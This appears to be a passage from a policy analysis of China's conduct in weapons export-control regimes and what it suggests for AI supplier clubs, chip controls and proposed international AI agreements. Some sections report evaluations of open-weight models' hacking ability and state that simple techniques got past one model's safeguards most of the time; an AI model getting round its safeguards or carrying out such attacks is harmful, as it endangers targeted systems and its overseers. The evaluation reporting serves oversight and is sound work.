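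China's export control lists matched the Wassenaar Arrangement's less closely. The Chinese arms list of 2002 covers most of the same weapons, but in broad categories and vague terms that a company could exploit. China's dual-use rules covered only part of the Wassenaar list when Huang reviewed them in 2012. Chinese officials told Huang that membership in Wassenaar offered them little. They also saw no point in pursuing it while the missile regime kept China out.

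| Field | China's standing | Its control list | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Member since 2004 | Follows the group's list | Extra reactors for Pakistan |
| Missiles | Informal promises, application pending | Nearly identical to the regime's | Companies supplying Iran, Pakistan and North Korea |
| Chemical and biological | Talks only | Covers the group's main items | Weak enforcement in a huge industry |
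| Arms and dual-use | Talks only | Overlaps in part | Vague categories, and doubtful arms sales |

Membership seems to have had little effect on what China wrote into law. China matched the Australia Group's biological list without being a member, but in late 2005, more than a year after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it still hadn't published the revised nuclear list it had promised. China says it has since kept that list consistent with the group's.

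Membership gave several nuclear suppliers a forum where they could press China together about Chashma, although they got only a short answer. On missiles, by contrast, the United States has had to take its complaints to Beijing directly. It raised a number of cases in 2022, and China left most unresolved, according to the State Department.

### What Chinese companies sell

American officials now say that the Chinese government has stopped transferring nuclear technology and complete missiles to weapons programmes, but they object to transfers by companies and individuals. In April 2026 the State Department said that entities in China were Iran's primary source of a range of equipment and technology for ballistic missiles. Between June 2023 and May 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese suppliers to Iran's missile programme at least four times, and it also penalised suppliers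 to Pakistan's missile programme.

Part of the problem may be that the government can't control its exporters. Bondaz and colleagues note that the state missile companies long had the same rank in the Communist Party's system as the ministries that were supposed to supervise them. The Foreign Ministry may not have known about some sales. China's chemical industry had about a third of all the facilities declared worldwide under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2005, the customs post at Dandong, on the North Korean border, lacked basic equipment for scanning vehicles. By 2012, China had publicly punished export control violations in only four or five cases.

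Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist at Brown University, thinks Beijing is nervous about such exports and may not have approved them (quoted in Defense Priorities, *China's missile, nuclear secrets still spreading despite promises of non-proliferation, report says*, 2026). Vann Van Diepen, a former American official, said in 2017 that China had not devoted enough effort to stopping the trade, and that after 20 years this "becomes a choice". His criticism is fair, since the Chinese government can police its population closely when it wants to. But the same firms sell ordinary machine tools and chemicals to thousands of customers, and no government catches every shipment.

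Almost all this evidence comes from the United States, which rarely publishes the intelligence behind its sanctions. The number of sanctions also depends on American policy towards Iran and China, so it is a poor measure of how much is being exported. China could answer many of the accusations by publishing how many licences it refuses, but in 2005 it released no such figures.

### Learning, bargaining or looking after friends

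One explanation is that Chinese officials came to see the spread of weapons as a danger to China too. Evan Medeiros argues, in a book summarised in the Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*, that American diplomacy gradually taught China to recognise the danger and change its behaviour. Gill and Medeiros point out in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that between 1992 and the end of the decade China signed three major arms control treaties that it had attacked for years. By 2003 it had stopped criticising the supplier regimes in its policy papers and was treating them as models, according to NTI. Chinese academics argued for stricter export controls at home even after the missile regime had turned China away.

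Others think China was bargaining. The Arms Control Association's article calls China's approach "bargain-embedded", meaning that China complied narrowly and for tactical reasons. This fits the timing of its big missile promises in 1992, 1994 and 2000, each of which came with relief from sanctions. The arms company NORINCO bargained more explicitly after the United States penalised it in December 2004. It offered to set up an internal compliance programme if Washington lifted the sanctions, but Washington refused.

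Some versions of this argument include American arms sales to Taiwan. President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in September 1992, and reports of M-11 missiles in Pakistan followed in December. China may have been retaliating, but it had already been helping Pakistan for a decade, so the timing is weak evidence of retaliation.

Learning and bargaining are hard to tell apart in the 1990s, because China was under American pressure throughout. The years after 2004 are a better test. If China had tightened its rules only to get into the missile regime, we would expect it to loosen them once the regime turned it away. Instead, it kept them and passed a broader export control law in 2020. This supports learning, but only weakly, because China had other reasons to keep the rules. American sanctions on Chinese firms continued, and China had found its own uses for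 export controls. SIPRI describes how China has used them since 2020 to retaliate against other governments.

The third explanation, that China follows the rules except where a close partner is concerned, fits the record best. It accounts for the reactors at Chashma, the missile components for Pakistan and perhaps the veto against India, and it is consistent with China's restraint in sales elsewhere. It explains the trade with Iran less well, since the Chinese government seems to tolerate those sales more than it directs them. The United States has behaved similarly, with the waiver for India and its new reading of the missile rules on drones.

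### What this suggests about a regime for AI

If China joined a supplier regime for AI, it would probably write the agreed control list into its own law fairly faithfully, as it has done for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods both inside and outside the existing regimes. It would probably also read the rules literally. A compute threshold could lead to models trained just below it, much as the missile limit was followed by missiles with a range of 280 kilometres. Members would want something like the "inherent capability" test, which covers what a product can do when its owner modifies it. They would also need a written list of existing contracts that the rules exempt, because the Chashma dispute arose from the lack of a list that everybody accepted.

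China would be harder to persuade on reporting. A regime that required governments to disclose their most capable models or announce large training runs would resemble the Hague Code more than a control list, and China has stayed out of the code for over twenty years. Enforcement could also be difficult. If China has trouble stopping small firms from shipping missile parts, it may have more trouble with model weights, which a company can send abroad without going through customs.

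These are guesses from very few cases. China applied successfully to the nuclear suppliers' group and unsuccessfully to the missile group, and the two control different goods. A few large state companies build reactors, while thousands of firms sell items useful for missiles, so China might have a better record on nuclear exports even if it had never joined the nuclear group. Zaborsky warned in 2004 that exclusion would encourage China to go on selling missile technology. Chinese companies did go on selling it, but membership in the missile group might not have stopped them, since China sold reactors to Pakistan while it was a member of the nuclear group.

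China's position has also changed since 2004, when it wanted American satellites and reactor technology and was asking to join groups whose rules other countries had written. It now has frontier AI laboratories and could help write the rules for AI from the beginning. The Soviet Union had that chance with the nuclear suppliers' rules and often favored stricter ones. China has never been a founding member of a supplier regime, so there is no direct evidence of how it would behave as one.

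## What measurements show about the concentration of AI capability

Supplier controls delayed weapons programmes when few countries made an essential good and buyers needed years to make their own. AI chips meet the first condition better than most nuclear goods do. The second condition does not hold for AI models, because other developers match a new model within months.

### How few suppliers there are

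Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Many steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) opposes nuclear-style controls on AI but agrees that the industry is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan dominates the production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia dominates chip design.

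A handful of governments could therefore control the whole chain. Each would have a lot of bargaining power, since no other country could quickly replace its companies. Taiwan would be a problem for a club that included China, which claims the island and would object to treating it as a state.

Controls on these chips need not affect many ordinary buyers. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence reports that in 2022 high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of advanced chips, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. The share must be higher now, but AI chips are still much easier to single out than the inverters Britain tried to control in 1978, which were also used in lifts.

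There are also few frontier developers. Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, because training costs were rising beyond what anyone else could pay. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and another increase of that size by 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the cost of leading models is growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year.

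### Where the compute is

Estimates of national shares differ because they measure different things. The figures of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China come from a UN scientific panel and cover only the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, counts the chips each country acquires. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

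According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), Epoch works mainly from customs records, which are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only 10 percent by performance, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

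| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | About 7 to 1 |

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage even higher, at nine to one. By any of these measures, a club of two states would cover more than 80 percent of the world's compute, so Naím's magic number for AI could be as low as two.

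The remaining share is still substantial in absolute terms. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate it grows about elevenfold in two years, so a country with a tenth of today's compute has slightly more than the whole world had two years ago. A state can therefore fall further behind the leaders each year and still eventually pass any fixed level of compute.

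Most compute is outside the largest data centres, so inspectors could not monitor it by watching a few giant buildings. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that more than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026, and that only three of the top 60 were in China. The very large data centres together have the capacity of about 12 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute), or about 27 percent of the compute deployed worldwide.

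### How far open-weight models trail

Releasing a model's weights gives the result of a training run to people who could not have paid for the run. Researchers usually measure how quickly this happens by finding when a closed model first reached the open model's test score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures, in days, how far behind open-weight models were on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

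Other estimates of the lag mostly fall between three and seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability matters more for a club concerned with security, and it seems to be somewhat longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

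| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on tests that keep them private. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. As Raschka points out, laboratories also have private models, so open models are further behind the best model in existence than behind the best one on sale.

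Even ten months is very short for a supplier regime. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took four years to correct one definition. A regime for AI would have to agree on its rules before a capability appeared, or control the release of weights, which would mean restricting its members' own companies as well as China's.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, before the company released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

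In one test, each model received 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and had to turn them into working attacks. The final stage of each attack lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached that stage. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks a month earlier, had reached step 11. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

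Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public would have found those models less helpful. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. One success in ten shows that the model could attack a small, badly protected company once given a way in, but is little evidence of how it would do against a well-defended one.

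The reassuring part of the result was out of date by September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could by then build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier and had restricted access to it. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

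Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch's experiments support the same conclusion. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome.

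### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Chips are harder to copy than models, but some still reach buyers whom the United States wants to refuse. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, but it could also arise if the two customs offices classified the same shipments differently. The comparison covers only one route, so the total smuggled could be larger.

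If smugglers paid $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $3.2 billion bought 80,000 chips. Liang's figures imply that the world has the equivalent of about 44 million H100s, and China has about a tenth of them, or 4.4 million. If the smuggled chips were H100s, they would add less than 2 percent to China's total.

But 80,000 chips are enough for a single training run. If each one does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they complete 10^26 operations in about 36 days. The January 2025 American control on model weights set its threshold at that number of operations. Smuggling that many chips barely changes the balance between the two countries, yet it could defeat a rule meant to keep a buyer from training even one model of that size.

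Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which the American rule of November 2026 is meant to prevent. Customs records show where a chip goes but not who uses it, so China's 10 percent probably understates the compute available to Chinese companies. Taiwanese records also omit any chips that China makes and packages at home. Those chips have to be estimated from other sources, and Chinese manufacturers have little reason to publish their output.

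### How long a threshold keeps its bite

Even if nobody smuggles anything, a threshold set in operations gets weaker as training methods improve. How quickly depends on the rate of improvement.

Suppose a regime requires approval for training runs above 10^26 operations because its members fear a capability that takes 10^27 operations to train today. If better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, training a model with that capability would take about 3.3 × 10^26 operations after one year, 1.1 × 10^26 after two and 3.7 × 10^25 after three. The compute needed would fall below the threshold after about 2.1 years.

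If the compute needed for a capability is M times the threshold today and falls by a factor of r each year, it will stay above the threshold for log M / log r years.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Capability takes 10 times the threshold today | Capability takes 100 times the threshold today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years |

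Setting the threshold ten times lower only doubles the time in the first column. These rates are assumptions. The true rate is hard to measure, but other evidence suggests it is fast. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. This finding concerns the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it.

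AISI's prices are also weak evidence of rapid improvement. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. Prices reflect profit margins and subsidies, so the compute used per task may have fallen by much less.

Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it applies only to a few frontier systems. But to keep covering systems with the same dangerous capability, it would have to fall, by two thirds every year in the example above, while the number of developers able to reach it grew. An average-sized data centre among the roughly 60 that Liang describes could already complete 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Officials using a single threshold would have to choose between tracking the frontier and tracking a fixed level of danger, and would need to say which they had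 chosen.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

An AI Frontiers article argues that measurements like these make nuclear non-proliferation the wrong model for AI. The nuclear regime is in effect an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. For nuclear weapons, that is plutonium or enriched uranium. The closest equivalent in AI is the chip, but chips are smuggled, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Technical knowledge can spread without limit. Controls delay the spread of AI capability, and the article recommends putting more effort into international standards like those that govern aviation.

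The article overstates the contrast between AI and nuclear technology. Nuclear knowledge also spreads, and Kemp's histories show that many countries built centrifuges from published reports. But they still had to enrich more uranium for every bomb. A better version of the argument is that model weights are the finished product and, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied. Once a laboratory releases a trained model, others can use it without paying to train their own.

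Defenders of chip controls reply that a copied model still needs chips to run on. Parrack thinks America's real edge over China is its compute, not its lead of a few months in research. More compute lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and put more AI workers into its economy or armed forces. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, illustrates the limit chips impose with the example of Moonshot, which stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

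Moonshot later released the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. This partly got around that limit because other companies, including those in countries that face no chip controls, could run the model on their own chips. The release extended Moonshot's reach but did not give it any compute for training its next model.

Another of AI Frontiers' arguments actually favours chip controls. According to the article, a nuclear weapon transforms a country's position as soon as it has one, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If so, a government has good reason to limit how much AI a rival can run, even if it can't keep the rival from having any. Nuclear suppliers could not settle for limiting the number of bombs, because a single bomb was enough to transform a country's position.

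The two sides mostly address different dangers. Breaking into Firefox takes a criminal one model and about $1,000, and chip controls will delay that by months at best. But a government that wants to run millions of AI researchers needs a large share of the world's chips, which the United States and its partners can probably deny it for several years. Belfield accepts that even this case depends on frontier training continuing to need huge concentrations of chips. That case would be much weaker if developers learned to spread a training run over many small sites, or if better algorithms made the largest data centres unnecessary.

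## Regimes and clubs designed on paper for AI

The American chip controls penalise China without setting a safety standard that China could meet. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would add one by allowing states to import advanced chips only if they regulated frontier AI properly.

### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield's proposal copies the way the NPT makes nuclear exports depend on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A new International AI Agency would set standards for national regulation and check that governments apply them. For example, a government might have to require a risk assessment before each frontier training run and independent tests before release. Parties to the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any state that did not meet the standards, and would reconsider once it did.

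Belfield thinks this needs the active support of only five governments: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Their companies dominate chip production, and these governments would not want a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut their own rules. Other states would join to keep getting chips. He expects that refusing to supply a state with chips would hurt it soon, because stockpiled chips go out of date within a few years at most.

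The agency would start by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and would inspect data centres only much later. Belfield points out that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections. Meanwhile, the exporting states would track chips through a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies. Later chips could have built-in security features. One would reveal a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message, and another would slow or stop the chip unless it kept receiving approval from outside.

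Belfield thinks China would probably stay out of the agency at first because of its rivalry with the United States, its anger at the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He responds to the charge that his agreement is hostile to China by pointing out that the current controls deny it chips whatever it does, while his agreement would give it a way to regain access.

That is an improvement in theory, but Beijing would have to believe that the United States would sell its best chips to its main rival once an inspector was satisfied. BIS has said that it wants to keep American technological superiority, and a Chinese safety certificate would not advance that aim.

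*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed a penalty that doesn't depend on chips alone. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or models, and China could be certified on the same terms as other states. Certified states would ban imports from uncertified ones if AI had been part of the supply chain, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Similarly, in aviation, an international body audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and countries can turn away airlines from states with poor oversight.

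Unlike Belfield's penalty, an import ban could hurt a country that makes its own chips. In this respect, the ban is closer to Nordhaus's tariff. But customs officers would have to know whether AI had helped to make a product, and AI will soon have helped to make nearly everything. The ban would then amount to a trade embargo, and few governments seem likely to impose one on China.

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

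The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks developers are not on track to control superintelligent AI, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Four of its researchers drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

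The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in the data centre. Smaller runs would need no permission. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities open to inspection.

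Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and that the transformer architecture behind today's language models alone cut it by a factor of about seven. They would therefore also ban research into better training methods. They dislike this part of their plan, but the reasoning is sound, because without the ban members would have to keep lowering the compute limit until it covered home computers.

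An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could change the limits at once, a power that no one has in the supplier regimes, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The inspection rules are weaker than they look because the council would have to agree to every challenge inspection of a suspected site. The United States and China could therefore each veto inspections of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues' proposal partly makes up for the weaker rules by relying on each government's own satellites and spies and by offering asylum to whistleblowers. Vetoing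 an inspection would also look suspicious.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt would probably gain a couple of years before someone else did. The halt therefore has to cover every country, but they don't think every country has to sign. The United States and China matter most to other countries' trade and security, so if both joined, they could attract or pressure the rest.

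Members could buy chips, which inspectors would then track. Non-members would face a presumption of denial for both chips and chip-making machines. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then go further to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues list avoiding such treatment as one of the benefits of joining.

Partial membership can therefore work only if the members are willing to coerce outsiders. Coercion is plausible against a small country that depends on both powers, but much less so against a nuclear-armed state. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the NPT and that North Korea did so after leaving it, but argue that even one such failure would be unacceptable with superintelligence.

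The draft addresses the problem of Taiwan's status with a nuclear precedent. Taiwan never signed the current nuclear arrangements as a state, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. It could admit inspectors to its chip factories under a similar agreement.

China would gain far more from this design than from Belfield's, including equal control of the council. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead and that neither government is worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

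### A joint project of middle powers

Other countries may not want to leave AI to the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies with strong AI research ("bridge powers") build frontier models together.

They argue that these countries must otherwise either rely on American or Chinese models, which the supplier can cut off, or avoid those models and let their economies and armed forces fall behind. Such a cutoff happened seven months later, in June 2026, when the US government barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended them for every customer (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

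Pooling makes sense because the cost of training a model is the same however many people use it. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $500 million in 2025, and that the computers for it will cost over $20 billion. They expect the European Union to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, with at least 100,000 AI chips each.

If each of those 500,000 chips did the work of three H100s, together they could complete 10^26 operations in about two days. But their compute would equal only about 3 percent of what the world already had in mid-2026. The project could probably train a good model, though keeping up with the leaders would be much harder. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the project would have to rely on better methods and on customers who value reliability.

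They are too optimistic about staff. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who left for American laboratories years ago, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would come back.

The project would be a club in the economist's sense. Members would share control of the models and have guaranteed access to them, and outsiders, including China, would have neither. But it would not restrain anyone else's training. It would add another frontier developer, and so another possible source of accidents, unless it displaced less careful developers. It would help safety indirectly, by giving members models of their own to bargain with.

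Belfield prefers a US-led joint project, modeled on the F-35 fighter, in which allies share the cost and the technology. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. The June 2026 order makes American leadership harder to argue for. According to Chan, Canada had announced a plan earlier that month to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies.

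### What company leaders have asked for

In May 2026 OpenAI supported the idea of a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, the body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. It sounds more like a forum than a supplier regime, because none of these tasks involves withholding anything from outsiders.

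Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a very different plan the next month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He calls for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making machines freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another with AI-powered weapons and reject the use of AI for repression. He wants membership to become steadily more attractive and staying outside steadily less so.

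The G7 leaders heard a version of this on 17 June, at a closed lunch in Évian, France. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance, and that nothing binding came of it. *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told CNBC that Amodei wanted members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and wanted China excluded. This secondhand account is thin evidence, but it matches Amodei's essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was also there, asked for an international forum with "globally accepted standards for testing".

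Amodei's later proposals give China a larger role. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) set out three steps for slowing AI down. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democracies would coordinate on standards and the pace of progress, and the democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes the international step as American coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

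China would then be asked to slow down while the controls that keep it behind stayed in place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal, which is closer to how penalties work in the economic models.

The companies have a large financial stake in these designs. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, some of which give away models that customers might otherwise pay Anthropic to provide. Anthropic's own *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* urges democracies not to squander their lead in compute.

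The lunch came only four days after Anthropic announced that it was closing its newest models to users. According to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), the leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" abroad access to advanced American models, which would let Anthropic sell to them again. OpenAI's interest is less clear, though global testing standards are less of a threat to a company that already tests its models carefully than to a newcomer.

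None of this shows that the proposals are wrong. Amodei has also asked for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's own models, which suggests that profit isn't his only motive. But when governments decide whom to exclude, they should probably get their advice from someone who doesn't compete with the excluded companies.

| Design | First members | What outsiders lose | Who checks | China's place |
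|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Chip-producing states and their allies | Advanced chips | An international agency | Outside at first, with a way in |
| Certified jurisdictions (Trager and colleagues) | Any certified state | Export markets, and perhaps chips | An international organisation that audits governments | Eligible for certification |
| Halt on superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | United States and China | Chips, chip-making machines and safety from disruption | American and Chinese inspectors, a technical body and spies | Joint leader with a veto |
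| Joint development (Abecassis and colleagues) | Middle powers | A share in the models | The members together | Outside |
| Coalition of democracies (Amodei) | Democracies | Chips and chip-making machines | Independent testers under national law | Outside, and a target of the controls |
| Global body (The Express Tribune, on OpenAI's idea) | Leading governments | A voice in the standards | The body would set benchmarks | Member under American leadership |

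### A training run outside the club

Suppose a government that belongs to no club owns a data centre with 100,000 H100s and starts to train a model. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run passes the MIRI researchers' limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. It passes 10^26, the level at which Belfield proposes that regulators step in, in 29 days.

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the members might know about the chips from their registry. They could refuse the government's next order, but it already has all the chips it needs for this run. The government never joined the agreement, so the agency has no right to inspect the site. The members could stop the run only if the chips needed continuing approval to work. Belfield puts that feature in the third of four phases, so chips sold before then would not have it.

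The refusal would take effect over years. If the world's AI compute keeps growing at its current rate, a data centre that gets no new chips would see its share shrink to about an eleventh of its present size in two years. But if training methods improve threefold each year, the same 29-day run would by then produce a model that takes 9 × 10^26 operations to train today. The agreement would therefore hold back a government that wants to stay at the frontier, but not one that needs only a single dangerous model. It would have the least effect on China, which makes its own chips and has far more of them than this data centre.

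Under the MIRI draft, the members would have to act before the training run began, since the run's seven hours would be too short for diplomacy. They would probably have the chance, because a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find one a tenth of that size. During construction, the United States and China could cut off the site's supply of chips, impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the work.

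All this assumes that the United States and China want the same thing. As nuclear suppliers, China has put its partner Pakistan ahead of the rules, and the United States has done the same for India. If the government hosting the data centre were a close partner of either power, the council could deadlock, and the other power would have to act alone or accept the run.

A smaller data centre, with 2,000 H100s, could pass the limit of 10^24 operations in about two weeks, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could find a site with 1,000. A run of 10^24 operations would use about a fifth of the compute that went into OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download. Yet under the draft, members should assume that an unauthorised run above the limit is an attempt at superintelligence. Few governments would risk a war over a model weaker than one already on the internet, and each run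 they let pass would make the limit less credible.

Scher and colleagues reasonably set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins. But a low limit is harder to enforce than a higher one, because members have to find smaller sites and punish less alarming training runs. The risk of a higher limit is that it might take effect only after the danger has begun.

China is the hardest outsider for Belfield's agreement to deal with. The MIRI draft includes China as a member, so its hardest case is a secret training run by China or the United States. Inspectors and spies would be looking for such a run in both countries, while members of Belfield's agreement would have fewer ways to detect one in China.

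### The dispute over a coalition of democracies

Critics of Amodei's coalition object mainly to whom it leaves out. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that a biological weapon or an AI that escapes control would harm people whether or not their governments belonged to the coalition. He thinks a closed group would lack the information it needs about the places where the risks arise and the consent it needs from those who are supposed to follow its rules. Developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyber defences leave many of them badly exposed.

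Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification. He also wants the most dangerous systems certified, and restricted where necessary, by a body with wider legitimacy than any coalition. He cites the NPT and the IAEA as institutions that governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

Amodei anticipates part of this in his essay. The coalition would begin with democracies because they agree most easily, then admit other countries that met its standards, and "ideally, the entire world would eventually join". Naím defended small groups in the same way. The difficulty is what China would have to do to join. Belfield would ask it to regulate its laboratories, which it might do for its own reasons. Amodei would also ask it to give up AI-powered repression, and so to change how it governs. Nordhaus's tariffs did little to enforce expensive rules, and Beijing would have to give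 up a great deal to follow this one.

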